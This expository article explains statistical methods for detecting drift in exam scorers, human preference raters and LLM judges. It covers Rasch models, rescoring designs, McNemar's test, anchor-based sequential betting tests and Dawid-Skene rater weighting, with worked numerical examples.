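Examination bodies kept records of how their scorers judged long before AI developers needed to. In 2024, 1,815 people scored the essays of 389,272 students in the Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature exam, which American high school students take for college credit, according to Price (2024), in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*. Each student wrote three essays, so each scorer had about 640 to mark on average. An essay should get the same mark on the last day of scoring as it would on the first. Some tests also reuse questions in later years to see whether students are improving. If scorers have become stricter, scores will fall even if students do just as well.

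### Separating a strict scorer from a weak essay

A low average mark can mean that the scorer is strict or that the essays were poor. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the two separately. For a task that scorers mark pass or fail, it assumes

P(pass) = σ(θ − δ − λ)

where θ is the writer's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, λ is the scorer's severity and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A writer with an ability of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0 passes 73.1% of the time with a scorer of severity 0, and 50% of the time with a scorer of severity 1. On a longer scale, the model applies to each step between neighbouring marks:

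ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Here P(k) is the chance of a mark of k, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k.

The model can compare two scorers only if something links their work. If each scorer marks essays from a different school, nobody can tell whether one scorer's lower marks reflect a stricter scorer or weaker essays. Examination bodies therefore give scorers some essays in common, or shuffle the essays so that each scorer gets a similar mix.

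To allow for drift, statisticians give each scorer a separate severity for each period, such as a day, written λᵣₜ for scorer r in period t. A simpler version has one term per period for all scorers together, but it stays at zero if half of them become stricter and the other half more lenient by the same amount. With either version, examiners need shuffled or repeated essays to detect a shift that all scorers share, because marks would fall in the same way if everyone became stricter on Wednesday or if Wednesday's essays were worse.

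Separate estimates for each day are also noisy, because each rests on only one day's essays. A Bayesian version of the model, which combines the data with prior assumptions, makes each period's severity depend on the last:

λᵣₜ ~ Normal(λᵣ,ₜ₋₁, sᵣ)

The standard deviation sᵣ measures how much scorer r's severity tends to change from one period to the next. Suppose we know that a scorer's severity on Monday was 0, and Tuesday's essays alone suggest 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. If this scorer's severity typically moves by 0.1 a day, the best estimate for Tuesday is only 0.06, since most of the apparent change is probably noise. If it typically moves by 0.6, the estimate is 0.48. Using the previous period's severity in this way helps most when each scorer has marked few essays per period, but it can hide a sudden change in a scorer whose sᵣ is small.

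### Which kinds of drift the model finds

Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested Rasch methods on simulated marks. Some simulated scorers became harsher or more lenient over time, some moved towards the middle or the ends of the scale, and some became more accurate with practice or less accurate with fatigue. The methods were good at identifying changes in harshness and in use of the scale, particularly when the change was moderate or large. They detected practice or fatigue more than half the time only when the effect was very large. False alarms stayed close to the expected rate.

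Simple arithmetic may explain much of the difference. Suppose we compare 50 essays from the start of a session with 50 from the end. If the scorer's marks all fall by half a standard deviation, the gap between the two averages is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is usually enough to notice. If fatigue instead adds random error with a standard deviation half as large as the usual spread, the averages don't move and the spread grows by only 12%, which is less than one standard error.

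For a reward model, failing to detect random error is less serious than it sounds, because random error mostly weakens the reward, while a consistent shift can reverse it. But a tired rater may also start to use a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. That error would be systematic, and a test for a preference for longer answers could detect it.

In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed marks from the 2002 AP English Literature exam and found that some scorers' accuracy changed significantly during scoring, and others changed how they used the categories of the scale. A scorer who stops giving very high and very low marks can keep the same average, so tracking averages alone would miss the change. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007), an earlier study, used benchmark essays to look for changes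 in accuracy, category use and severity.

A statistically significant change in a scorer's marking is a weak reason for dismissal, because if an examination body tested 1,815 perfectly steady scorers at the usual 5% level, about 90 would appear to have changed. Many testing programmes check scorers by mixing answers that experts have already marked into the live work, as the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes. A programme may retrain or dismiss scorers who fall below a set level of agreement with the experts, and may have their work marked again.

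### Rescoring old answers

Examination bodies check whether this year's scorers are stricter than the previous group by having them mark a sample of old answers, then comparing the new marks with the original ones. This practice is called trend scoring. It is necessary because comparing scorers within one session can't show whether standards have changed since the last. However, the way examiners choose the old answers can make standards appear to have drifted when they haven't.

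Suppose that 20% of answers deserve to pass, and that scorers judge any answer correctly 80% of the time, both last year and this year. Last year's scorers passed 32% of the answers, half of them by mistake. The table shows what happens when this year's scorers, who are equally strict, mark a sample again.

| How the examiners choose the old answers | Passed last year | Pass this year | Same verdict |
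|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to last year's marks | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Half in proportion, half in equal numbers | 41% | 34% | 66% |
| Equal numbers of passes and fails | 50% | 37% | 63% |
| Passes only | 100% | 50% | 50% |

In every row but the first, the new scorers seem stricter and less reliable, although the scoring has not changed. This is because the samples contain too many of last year's passes, and therefore too many answers that passed by mistake. The new scorers fail most of those answers. If last year's scorers had passed most answers, a sample with equal numbers of passes and fails would make the new scorers seem more lenient.

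In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the American testing organisation ETS, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) examined this problem by running 1,000 simulations under each of 78,750 conditions. The standard paired test kept false alarms under control when the sample was proportional. It gave far too many when the sample had equal numbers from each mark, and usually too many when the sample combined the two methods.

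Examiners can't rely on proportional samples alone. If only 2% of answers got the top mark, a proportional sample of 200 would include about four of them, too few to diagnose a problem with how scorers award it. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, uses a mixed design partly for this reason.

The solution is to compare like with like. It requires that last year's examiners had two people mark some of the answers independently. In the example, when the first scorer passed an answer, the second passed it 50% of the time, and when the first failed it, the second passed it 23.5% of the time. If this year's scorers pass the same shares of last year's passes and fails, there is no sign of drift, whatever the mix of answers in the sample. Donoghue and Sgammato combine the differences for each old mark k into one statistic:

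E = Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

Here xₖ and yₖ are the average second marks from the two years, sₖ is the standard error of their difference, and wₖ is how common the mark k was originally. In the simulation, this statistic raised a false alarm about 2% of the time under all three designs. It detected 79% of real changes on average, though most of the simulated changes in strictness were large. With only 50 answers, it often missed the smaller ones. It also detected changes in strictness or leniency better than declines in scorers' ability to tell good answers from bad.

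The choice of answers distorts measures of agreement too. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, show this for the share of identical marks, as in the last column of the table. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* shows that kappa can rise or fall for the same reason. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem. In the example, the odds of a second pass are 3.25 times as high after a first pass as after a first fail, and this ratio is the same in any sample that includes both first passes and first fails. But it is unclear how best to use the odds ratio when there are more than two possible marks.

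Donoghue and colleagues note that the same problem arises when a computer program does either round of scoring, so it would affect a developer who has a language model re-judge a selection of old human labels. The solution may be harder for AI developers to use, because OpenAI's early projects usually had only one rater judge each comparison, leaving few independent second judgements.

### Testing preference labels for drift

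Severity cancels out when a rater chooses between two answers, but the value that the rater puts on a feature such as length or confidence can still drift. A developer could adapt the Rasch model to this by writing

P(rater r prefers A to B in period t) = σ(Δ + γᵣₜx)

where Δ is the answers' true difference in score, γᵣₜ is the bonus that this rater gives to the feature, and x is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. In the Ramaphosa example, γ is the bonus for sounding sure, which rises from 0 to 2 when the raters' judgement shifts. The developer could let each period's γ depend on the last, just as the exam model does with severity.

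If raters judge the same pairs twice, a much simpler test is available. Suppose that each of 200 pairs contains a shorter answer, A, and a longer one, B, and that the raters judge every pair in spring and again in autumn. They give the same verdict on 156 pairs. On 30 pairs they move from A to B, and on 14 they move from B to A. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the verdict changed:

(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 5.8

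A value this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the raters' preferences had stayed the same, so the raters have probably come to favour longer answers. If 22 verdicts had moved each way, the test would give 0. Test–retest consistency is 78% in both cases because it measures only how often raters change their verdicts, while drift appears in the direction of those changes. The 68% consistency of the ten participants who compared pairs three days apart, for example, doesn't tell us whether their preferences had shifted.

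The test works even if some pairs are much harder than others. If a rater has the same chance p of choosing B both times, the chance of choosing A and then B is (1 − p)p, the same as the chance of choosing B and then A. If p rises to q the second time, the two chances become (1 − p)q and p(1 − q), which differ by q − p. The difference between the two counts therefore estimates the average shift. Here it is 16 out of 200, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14.

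Several details of the design matter:

- **The feature:** A and B have to stand for something like shorter and longer. If they only mean the left and right answers on a screen that shows them in random order, moves towards longer answers will appear in both counts and cancel out.
- **The choice of pairs:** A developer worried about length might repeat only the pairs in which raters had chosen the longer answer. All the changes would then go the other way. With 44 changes, the test would give 44, overwhelming evidence of a drift that may not exist. This is the passes-only row of the exam table in another form.
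- **The number of repeats:** If raters change about 22% of their verdicts, the developer needs roughly 270 repeats for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8 points. For a shift of 4 points, the number is about 1,100.
- **The raters:** One person who has changed a lot could account for most of the excess. If half the raters have moved towards longer answers and the other half away from them, the totals will balance. The developer should therefore look at each rater's changes as well as the total.

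### Hidden repeats in a study of irritating prose

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) used this test on its own raters. The study investigated why the phrase "rather than" has become so common in papers on language technology. Two of the researchers, A1 and A2, read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. They labelled the uses in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 items each person had seen early on came up again later under new identifiers.

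A1 gave 61 of the 80 repeated items the same label as before, and A2 gave 67 the same label. A1 changed a label to "annoying" three times and from "annoying" to something else four times. A2 changed a label to "annoying" twice and never changed one from it. The exact form of McNemar's test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of 1 for A1 and 0.5 for A2, so it detected no drift in either rater.

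With so few changes, however, it could hardly have found any. The p-value can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six changes, even if they all go the same way. "Annoying" was a rare label, and most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". To monitor a rare judgement, a developer would need many more repeats, ideally of items near the borderline, and would have to find those items without relying on the raters' earlier verdicts, for instance by asking other people.

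The repeats also came within each batch, so they could not detect a change between days, though there are signs of one. A2 found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch, 10.0% in the second, and 5.0% in a later set. The rate changed little during either batch. A1's rate was about 11.5% in both batches but rose to 17.9% in the later set, and A1 reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Each set contained different examples, so some of this variation may be chance. To measure a change between days, the researchers would have had to repeat items from the first day on later days.

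They also protected their main comparison by showing items from 2019 and 2026 in random order. A rater who becomes more irritable over the session will then be harsher on items from both years, which distorts the overall rate more than the difference between the years. AI developers can do the same when comparing two models by mixing both models' answers throughout each session.

### Following one person through a session

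If the correct answers are known, a developer can check whether a rater's judgement has changed without having them repeat any items. CIFAR-10H is a public dataset that records, in order, the answers of 2,571 online workers who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images and the last 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, and nine of those workers had passed the dataset's attention checks.

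That is 0.7% of the workers. If all 2,571 had been 95% accurate throughout, chance would produce so large a fall in just one or two of them, though it would do so more often among less accurate workers. Harder images don't explain the falls, since other workers did well on the same images. To estimate the effect of fatigue on the whole group, one would also have to count the workers who improved by more than 10 points, for the same reason that McNemar's test counts changes in both directions.

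Mou and colleagues picked out three people whose accuracy followed very different courses:

| Worker | Attention checks passed | Accuracy during the session |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 6 of 10 | Nearly perfect for about 120 images, then a steep fall |
| 1004 | 9 of 10 | A drop to about 15% around images 100–120, then a full recovery |
| 54 | 8 of 10 | An early rise, a long near-perfect stretch, then a decline and partial recovery |

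The ten attention checks were spread over the session, so a lapse of 20 images would overlap with only about one of them. Worker 1004 could therefore pass nine checks and still get most of those 20 images wrong. Comparing the two halves of the session revealed this lapse because it fell in the second half. If it had come around images 90–110, accuracy would have fallen about equally in both halves, and the comparison would have missed it. A running average over 20 images would reveal the lapse in either place.

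Time of day can also affect judgement. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If raters judge a set of pairs in the morning and again in the afternoon, a developer could mistake an effect of the hour for a lasting change in the raters' preferences.

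### Where preference raters differ from exam scorers

When this year's scorers mark last year's essays, many of them are seeing those essays for the first time. A rater who is retested on the same pairs may remember some and repeat the earlier verdicts to be consistent, in which case the test will underestimate drift. If this happened with half the pairs in the example, the counts of 30 and 14 would shrink to about 15 and 7, and McNemar's test would give 2.9, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. Leaving a longer gap before the retest helps, as does avoiding memorable subjects. Giving the old pairs to new raters removes the problem of memory, but the test then measures the difference between two groups of people.

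Examiners can also compare a scorer's marks with the agreed marks for benchmark essays, so they can tell when the scorer has become less accurate. Preference labels often have no such reference. The test may show that raters now favour longer answers, but it can't show whether they were right before or are right now. They may have become lazy, or they may have learned that the short answers leave out important warnings.

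The material also changes faster in AI training than in exams. An exam question stays the same, and next year's students will answer it in much the same ways. A new version of a language model may write answers unlike anything in the old pairs, and raters who are steady on the old material may still respond to the new style in a way nobody has measured. Old answers may also become easy to recognise, as the test items did in OpenAI's 2019 summarization project. Raters who recognise an old item may guess that it is a test and take more care over it than over the rest of their work.

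## Fixed test items that show whether the judge or the model has changed

Suppose a judge scores a sample of an assistant's answers every day, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.74 within a week. Either the assistant has got worse or the judge has become stricter. If the developer mistakes one for the other, it may withdraw a sound update or leave a faulty one in place.

The judge is now often another language model instructed to grade answers, and such judges change too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had up to 12 models mark each of 2,377 school essays. Severity differed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider, by as much as 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian school-leaving exam. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges in two model families and found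 only one upgrade that clearly improved accuracy.

Examination bodies periodically rescore old answers to see whether standards have changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has a model judge rescore old answers continuously and adds a rule for deciding whether the judge or the assistant caused a fall in scores.

### Anchors that only the judge can move

In Li's set-up, a cheap model scores every answer the assistant gives, and a stronger model, the judge, scores 30% of them. The main monitor combines both sets of scores and raises an alarm when quality on any topic and criterion drops clearly below its starting level. It treats the judge's scores as correct, so it can't distinguish a worse assistant from a stricter judge.

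The anchors are 200 answers that people rated before monitoring began. After every five new answers, the current judge scores one anchor picked at random. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor records

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the people agree. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors, which may differ from 0.5. A judge that has always been more generous than people has a higher baseline.

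Changes in the assistant don't affect the anchors, because their text and human scores stay the same. If the average gap between the judge's scores and these human scores shifts, the judge must have changed. "Judge" here means everything that produces the score, including the instructions the judging model receives.

### How the evidence builds up

A developer will want to check the gap after every anchor, but ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once, on a number of observations fixed in advance. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that this guarantee fails when people can look at the results at any time and stop when they like.

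Li instead uses testing by betting, which *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces back to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins. The evidence that the judge has become stricter starts at 1, like a gambler's first dollar. The monitor chooses a stake, λ, before each anchor, and afterwards multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and a new judge's gap is always 0.4. This means its scores have fallen by 0.2, because the formula for the gap halves the difference. With a stake of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.1. Starting from 1, the evidence reaches 37.4 after 38 anchors and passes a threshold of 40 at the 39th. At one anchor for every five answers, this takes 195 answers.

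If the judge hasn't changed, the gap varies around 0.5. A gap of 0.4 followed by one of 0.6 multiplies the evidence by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the evidence shrinks slightly. As long as the monitor sets the stake before seeing the result, the average multiplier for an unchanged judge is exactly 1 whatever the stake, so the expected value of the evidence stays at 1.

This is why the threshold stays valid however often the developer checks the evidence. If the developer stops as soon as the evidence reaches 40, and the probability of this ever happening with an unchanged judge is p, then the expected evidence on stopping is at least 40p, because evidence can't be negative. A fair bet keeps that expectation at 1, so p is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. *Interactive rank testing by betting* (2020) notes that if an experiment falls short of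 the threshold, researchers can also extend it without any statistical correction.

A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient. If each bet has a 2.5% risk, the total risk is at most 5%. Li tested five criteria in both directions, which makes ten bets, and accepted a total risk of 10%, so the threshold is 10 / 0.1 = 100. In the example, the bet would reach that threshold at the 49th anchor.

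A larger stake makes the evidence grow faster after a real change and shrink faster if the gap moves the other way. Li's program calculates the stake from the earlier gaps by dividing their average difference from the baseline by the average squared difference, so the stake is small when the gaps are erratic. The stake is capped at 2 when the baseline is 0.5, because a larger stake could make the evidence negative.

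The guarantee depends on an exact baseline. Li's simulations reuse stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live judge may score the same answer slightly differently each time, so a baseline from a single round of scoring could contain some error. If the monitor runs for long enough, it will report that error as a change. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would delay this false alarm.

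### Attributing the alarm

Li's rule attributes an alarm to the assistant if only the main monitor raises it, and to the judge if only the anchors do. If both raise alarms, the rule still attributes them to the judge when the anchor alarm came first or followed the main one within a set number of answers, which Li calls the guard window.

The rule gives the anchors priority because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which can set off the main alarm even when the assistant hasn't changed. If the assistant gets worse at the same time as the judge changes, the verdict is still "judge", and the developer has to recalibrate the judge before finding out that the assistant has a problem too.

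Evidence from the anchors therefore has to accumulate fast enough to keep up with the main monitor. Li simulated a judge whose scores dropped by 0.25. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored every five answers, it never did. The anchor alarm needed a similar number of rescored anchors in both cases, a median of 21 in the first and 24 in the second, but this took 420 answers on the slower schedule and 120 on the faster one. On the slower schedule, the main monitor usually raised its alarm first.

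Making the main monitor more sensitive can therefore make the verdicts worse. When the judge had stricter instructions and the anchors were unchanged, wrong verdicts rose from 7% to 33% of runs as the strong judge's share of scored answers rose from 10% to 30%. A longer guard window helps without raising the risk of wrongly attributing a fault to the judge, but the developer has to wait longer before acting on a real fault in the assistant.

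### Two real changes of judge

Li tested the method on assistant answers from a public dataset, HelpSteer2, and on the human ratings of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project. Each run had 1,200 answers, and the change came at the 300th. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the judge but received stricter instructions, such as to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt.

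| Change | Material | Verdict "judge" | Verdict "assistant" | No alarm | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Assistant answers | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 | 498 answers |
| New version | Summaries | 50 of 60 | 0 | 10 | 555 answers |
| Stricter instructions | Assistant answers | 110 of 120 | 10 | 0 | 370 answers |
| Stricter instructions | Summaries | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 | 205 answers |

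The figure of 60 out of 60 slightly overstates the anchors' performance. In Li's comparison with other tests, the anchors found the same change in 97% of runs, which suggests that two of the 60 alarms came before the judge had changed. Li calls the replacement a silent version bump, but moving from a Pro model to a smaller Flash model is a bigger change than a routine update.

The new judge was also more lenient, by up to 0.07 points, and the main monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall. The monitor was therefore very unlikely to raise a false alarm about the assistant, so the zeros in the first two rows are weak evidence of how well the rule works. The same design would also have raised no alarm in April 2025, when users' ratings of GPT-4o went up.

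The stricter instructions are the harder test because they set off the main monitor. In half of the 120 runs, the assistant had also deteriorated, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs. When only the judge had changed, the rule was right in 57 of 60 runs on assistant answers. These results use a guard window of 300 answers. With a window of 50, the total number of correct verdicts falls from 110 to 91.

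Li also ran the usual alternative, a z-test on the most recent anchors, repeated at the 5% level after each new anchor. On assistant answers, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed, as often as 27 independent tests would. In the runs with a change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. The betting test raised a false alarm in 3% of unchanged runs. Page–Hinkley, a classical method that adds up departures from the baseline, kept false alarms to 8% after Li calibrated it on separate data, but it detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

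The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, and the anchors accounted for about a third of that. Larger changes can be detected with fewer anchors. Sunkavalli detected four of five changes by comparing old and new scores for the same 20 essays, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Comparing each essay with its own earlier score probably helped, because it removes the differences between essays. Sunkavalli also lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the study when its provider restricted it as a legacy model, and a baseline can't be recorded once a judge is unavailable.

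### Changes that an average can hide

Li's test follows the average gap, but a judge can change in other ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score research proposals. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score. It had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones, though the rise in its average score looks like leniency. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal.

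Recalibrating the average can't repair a judge whose scores have bunched together or one that now ranks the answers differently. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend making about 200 test calls before a new judge goes into use. The developer first checks for bunched scores, then for a changed ranking, and recalibrates only if it finds neither.

The results for Google's Gemma also show that the measured change in strictness depends on the choice of anchors. On 48 anchors, the new version was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations. On 220 other proposals, the measured difference was 0.11, and the true difference could have been zero. The new version was much stricter on the weakest third of those proposals (by 0.80) and more lenient on the strongest third (by 0.43). If a developer had taken its anchors from an early, weak assistant, a judge like this would look stricter on the anchors while scoring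 the improved assistant's answers more leniently.

### When the judges are people

The same test can work with preference labels if the anchors are pairs of answers. The monitor then replaces the gap with a 1 if the rater picks, say, the longer answer, and a 0 otherwise.

A model judge has no memory of earlier calls unless the developer supplies one, but human raters may recognise an item they have seen before. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviews studies of radiologists who saw the same images again. Their memory for sets of 20 to 40 images was slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to a few days, and after 50 days they consciously remembered none of the images.

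Li's design doesn't require anyone to judge an anchor twice, because the comparison is with an average over the whole set. A rater who sees ten anchors a week could judge 200 in 20 weeks without a repeat. Raters can still warn each other about anchors, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions workers flagging test questions from small pools. According to *SemStyle* (2018), the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower never gave a worker the same test question twice, so the number of test questions limited how much work each person could do.

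Test items that are good for catching careless raters may be poor for catching drift. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend items with near-certain answers in the same format as the ordinary work. In their experiment with 90 raters, mistakes on such items were a better sign of poor work elsewhere than mistakes on obvious checks like "Please select the first option". But if raters start to give one extra point for length, they still choose a shorter answer that is better by 4 points 95.3% of the time, compared with 98.2% before. On an evenly matched pair, their choice of the longer answer rises from 50% to 73.1%. Even with the ideal stake, the betting test would need about 217 near-certain pairs to reach a threshold of 40, but only about 33 evenly matched ones. A developer who wants to detect both carelessness and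 drift therefore needs near-certain items as well as evenly matched ones.

A rater who judges 200 pairs a week, 5% of them anchors, takes more than three weeks to judge 33 anchors. If the rater's preference for longer answers rises only from 50% to 60%, the test needs about 180 anchors. Those would take 18 weeks, three times as long as the typical contract that Lambert describes. Including more anchors each week would shorten the wait, but Liu, Ihler and Steyvers point out in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* that each worker can answer only a limited number of items, so every anchor displaces a pair that the developer wanted judged.

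Thirty raters together would supply 180 anchors in less than a week, but pooling their answers can hide shifts in opposite directions. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 25 people marked manipulation techniques in invented dialogues. Each person labelled the same 30 texts before and after two weeks of labelling other texts. The average number of techniques marked per text barely changed, from 2.43 to 2.42, but it rose from 2.06 to 2.29 among the psychologists and communication experts and fell from 2.68 to 2.51 among the teachers, parents and adolescents. After first labelling the 30 texts, everyone attended a session to clear up misunderstandings, so experience may not be the only cause of these shifts.

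Turnover, by contrast, can change the pooled figure a lot. In one round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning raters found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Adding the new rater raised the average from 27% to 40%. Tracking each rater separately avoids this problem, but a new rater has no personal baseline until they have judged a fair number of anchors, and if their judgement shifts during that time, the baseline will include the shift.

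### Replacing old anchors

As the assistant changes, its answers gradually stop resembling the anchors. Li suggests relabelling the anchors periodically to set a new baseline, but doing this often can hide slow drift. Suppose raters' choice of the longer answer on evenly matched pairs rises by two percentage points every three months. If the developer resets the baseline each time, each comparison shows a rise of only two points, although the total after two years is 16. Keeping some of the oldest anchors with their original baseline would reveal the full rise. The developer can also have the same raters judge old and new anchors in the same weeks, so that results on the two sets can be compared.

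Relabelling is also a way to check the original human labels, which may be wrong. Li's test won't detect those mistakes. Each human score enters both the baseline and the later gaps, so it cancels out of the average change, leaving half the change in the judge's own average score. The human labels only reduce the noise, by accounting for some answers being better than others.

Suppose the original raters and the first judge both gave the confident "Jacob Zuma" reply 0.8 out of 1, for a gap of 0.5. A better judge detects the mistake and gives the reply 0.2, and the gap drops to 0.2. If this happens on many anchors, the monitor will correctly report that the new judge is stricter. But a developer who then recalibrated the new judge to match the old baseline would bring the original raters' mistake back into the scores. Before recalibrating, the developer should have somebody check the facts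 in the anchors whose scores have moved most.

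## Estimating each rater's reliability and weighting the labels

An older family of methods estimates each rater's accuracy from the ordinary labels, without anchors. Training can then give more weight to labels from the more accurate raters.

### Accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where raters may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Its method alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each rater's accuracy. In its simplest form, with two possible answers, it can start from the majority answer to each item and take the share of a rater's answers that match the majority as a first estimate of that rater's accuracy, p. It then re-estimates the answers, weighting each rater's vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), and repeats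 both steps until the estimates settle.

A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. If two 60% raters disagree with the 90% rater, their combined weight is 0.81, so the 90% rater's label is chosen. The odds that this label is right are 4 to 1. It would take six 60% raters to outvote the 90% rater.

This looks circular, but the raters' agreement with each other really does contain the information. If their errors are independent, two raters with accuracies p and q agree with probability

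1/2 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1) / 2

In the example, the strong rater agrees with each weak one 58% of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 52% of the time. Those figures fit accuracies of either 90%, 60% and 60% or 10%, 40% and 40%, and no others. To choose between them, the method has to assume that raters are mostly right, so it can't detect a reversal that affects everyone, like the one in the Ramaphosa example.

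*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on 12 simulated raters, two of whom were usually wrong. With three labels per item, the method got 88.2% of answers right, compared with 81.2% for majority voting. The gap shrank to about three points when mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones. The method gives a negative weight to a rater who is usually wrong, so it can use even deliberately wrong labels.

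The full version estimates a separate error rate for every combination of true answer and wrong recorded answer, which means six numbers per rater when there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full version often overfits small datasets. Both versions need several raters to label the same items, which mostly didn't happen in the early OpenAI projects.

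### When weak raters make the same mistakes

According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the method's key assumption is that raters' answers are independent given the true answer. Suppose the two weak raters are still right 60% of the time but tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both ask the same chatbot.

| Weak raters agree with each other | Estimated accuracy, strong rater | Estimated accuracy, weak raters | Final answers correct |
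|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (independent errors) | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 62.5% | 66% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 58% | 100% | 60% |

The method ranks the weak raters above the strong one once the weak raters agree with each other more than 58% of the time, only six percentage points more than they would if their errors were independent. Collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct the ranking.

A rater's agreement score also depends on who else labels the same items. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) points out that most workers on Mechanical Turk label a small fraction of the items. If a careful worker shares items with five others and three are very unreliable, the careful worker's score will make them look unreliable too. In simulations, *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) found that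 a high proportion of inaccurate raters worsened the estimated weights even on complex tasks, where one might expect their wrong answers to differ from one another.

The method also assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes. If a rater's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% halfway through a project, the method estimates it at about 75% and gives all of that rater's labels a weight of 1.10. That is half the correct weight for the early labels and nearly three times the correct weight for the later ones.

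When each pair of answers has only one label, a developer can use the reward model to judge that label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, found that the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers indicates how good the label is. They adjust training accordingly and report better-aligned models on several human preference datasets. But the reward model is trained on the same labels, so if most of them favour confident wrong answers, the correct minority will probably look like bad data.

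### Two ways to audit a rater

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two audits of hired raters. An expert can relabel a sample of the rater's pairs, or the rater can judge some pairs twice. Both audits estimate η, the share of pairs on which the rater judges carefully instead of guessing, which Cai and Li also tried to estimate for ChatGPT's users. The chances of a match are

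with the expert: (1 + cη) / 2, where c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

with the rater's own earlier choice: (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. Careful raters also change their minds on a fraction δ/2 of the repeats.

If the two answers are close in quality, p and pₑ are near one half and c is near zero, so a careful rater matches the expert only slightly more often than a careless one. The table shows how many labels an audit needs for an 80% chance of catching a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs, with a 5% risk of flagging a fully careful rater.

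| Audit | Careful rater matches | Partly careless rater matches | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs (95% prefer the same answer) | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 100 |
| Expert, close pairs (70% prefer the same answer) | 58.0% | 56.4% | About 5,900 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.02 | 99.0% | 89.2% | About 30 |
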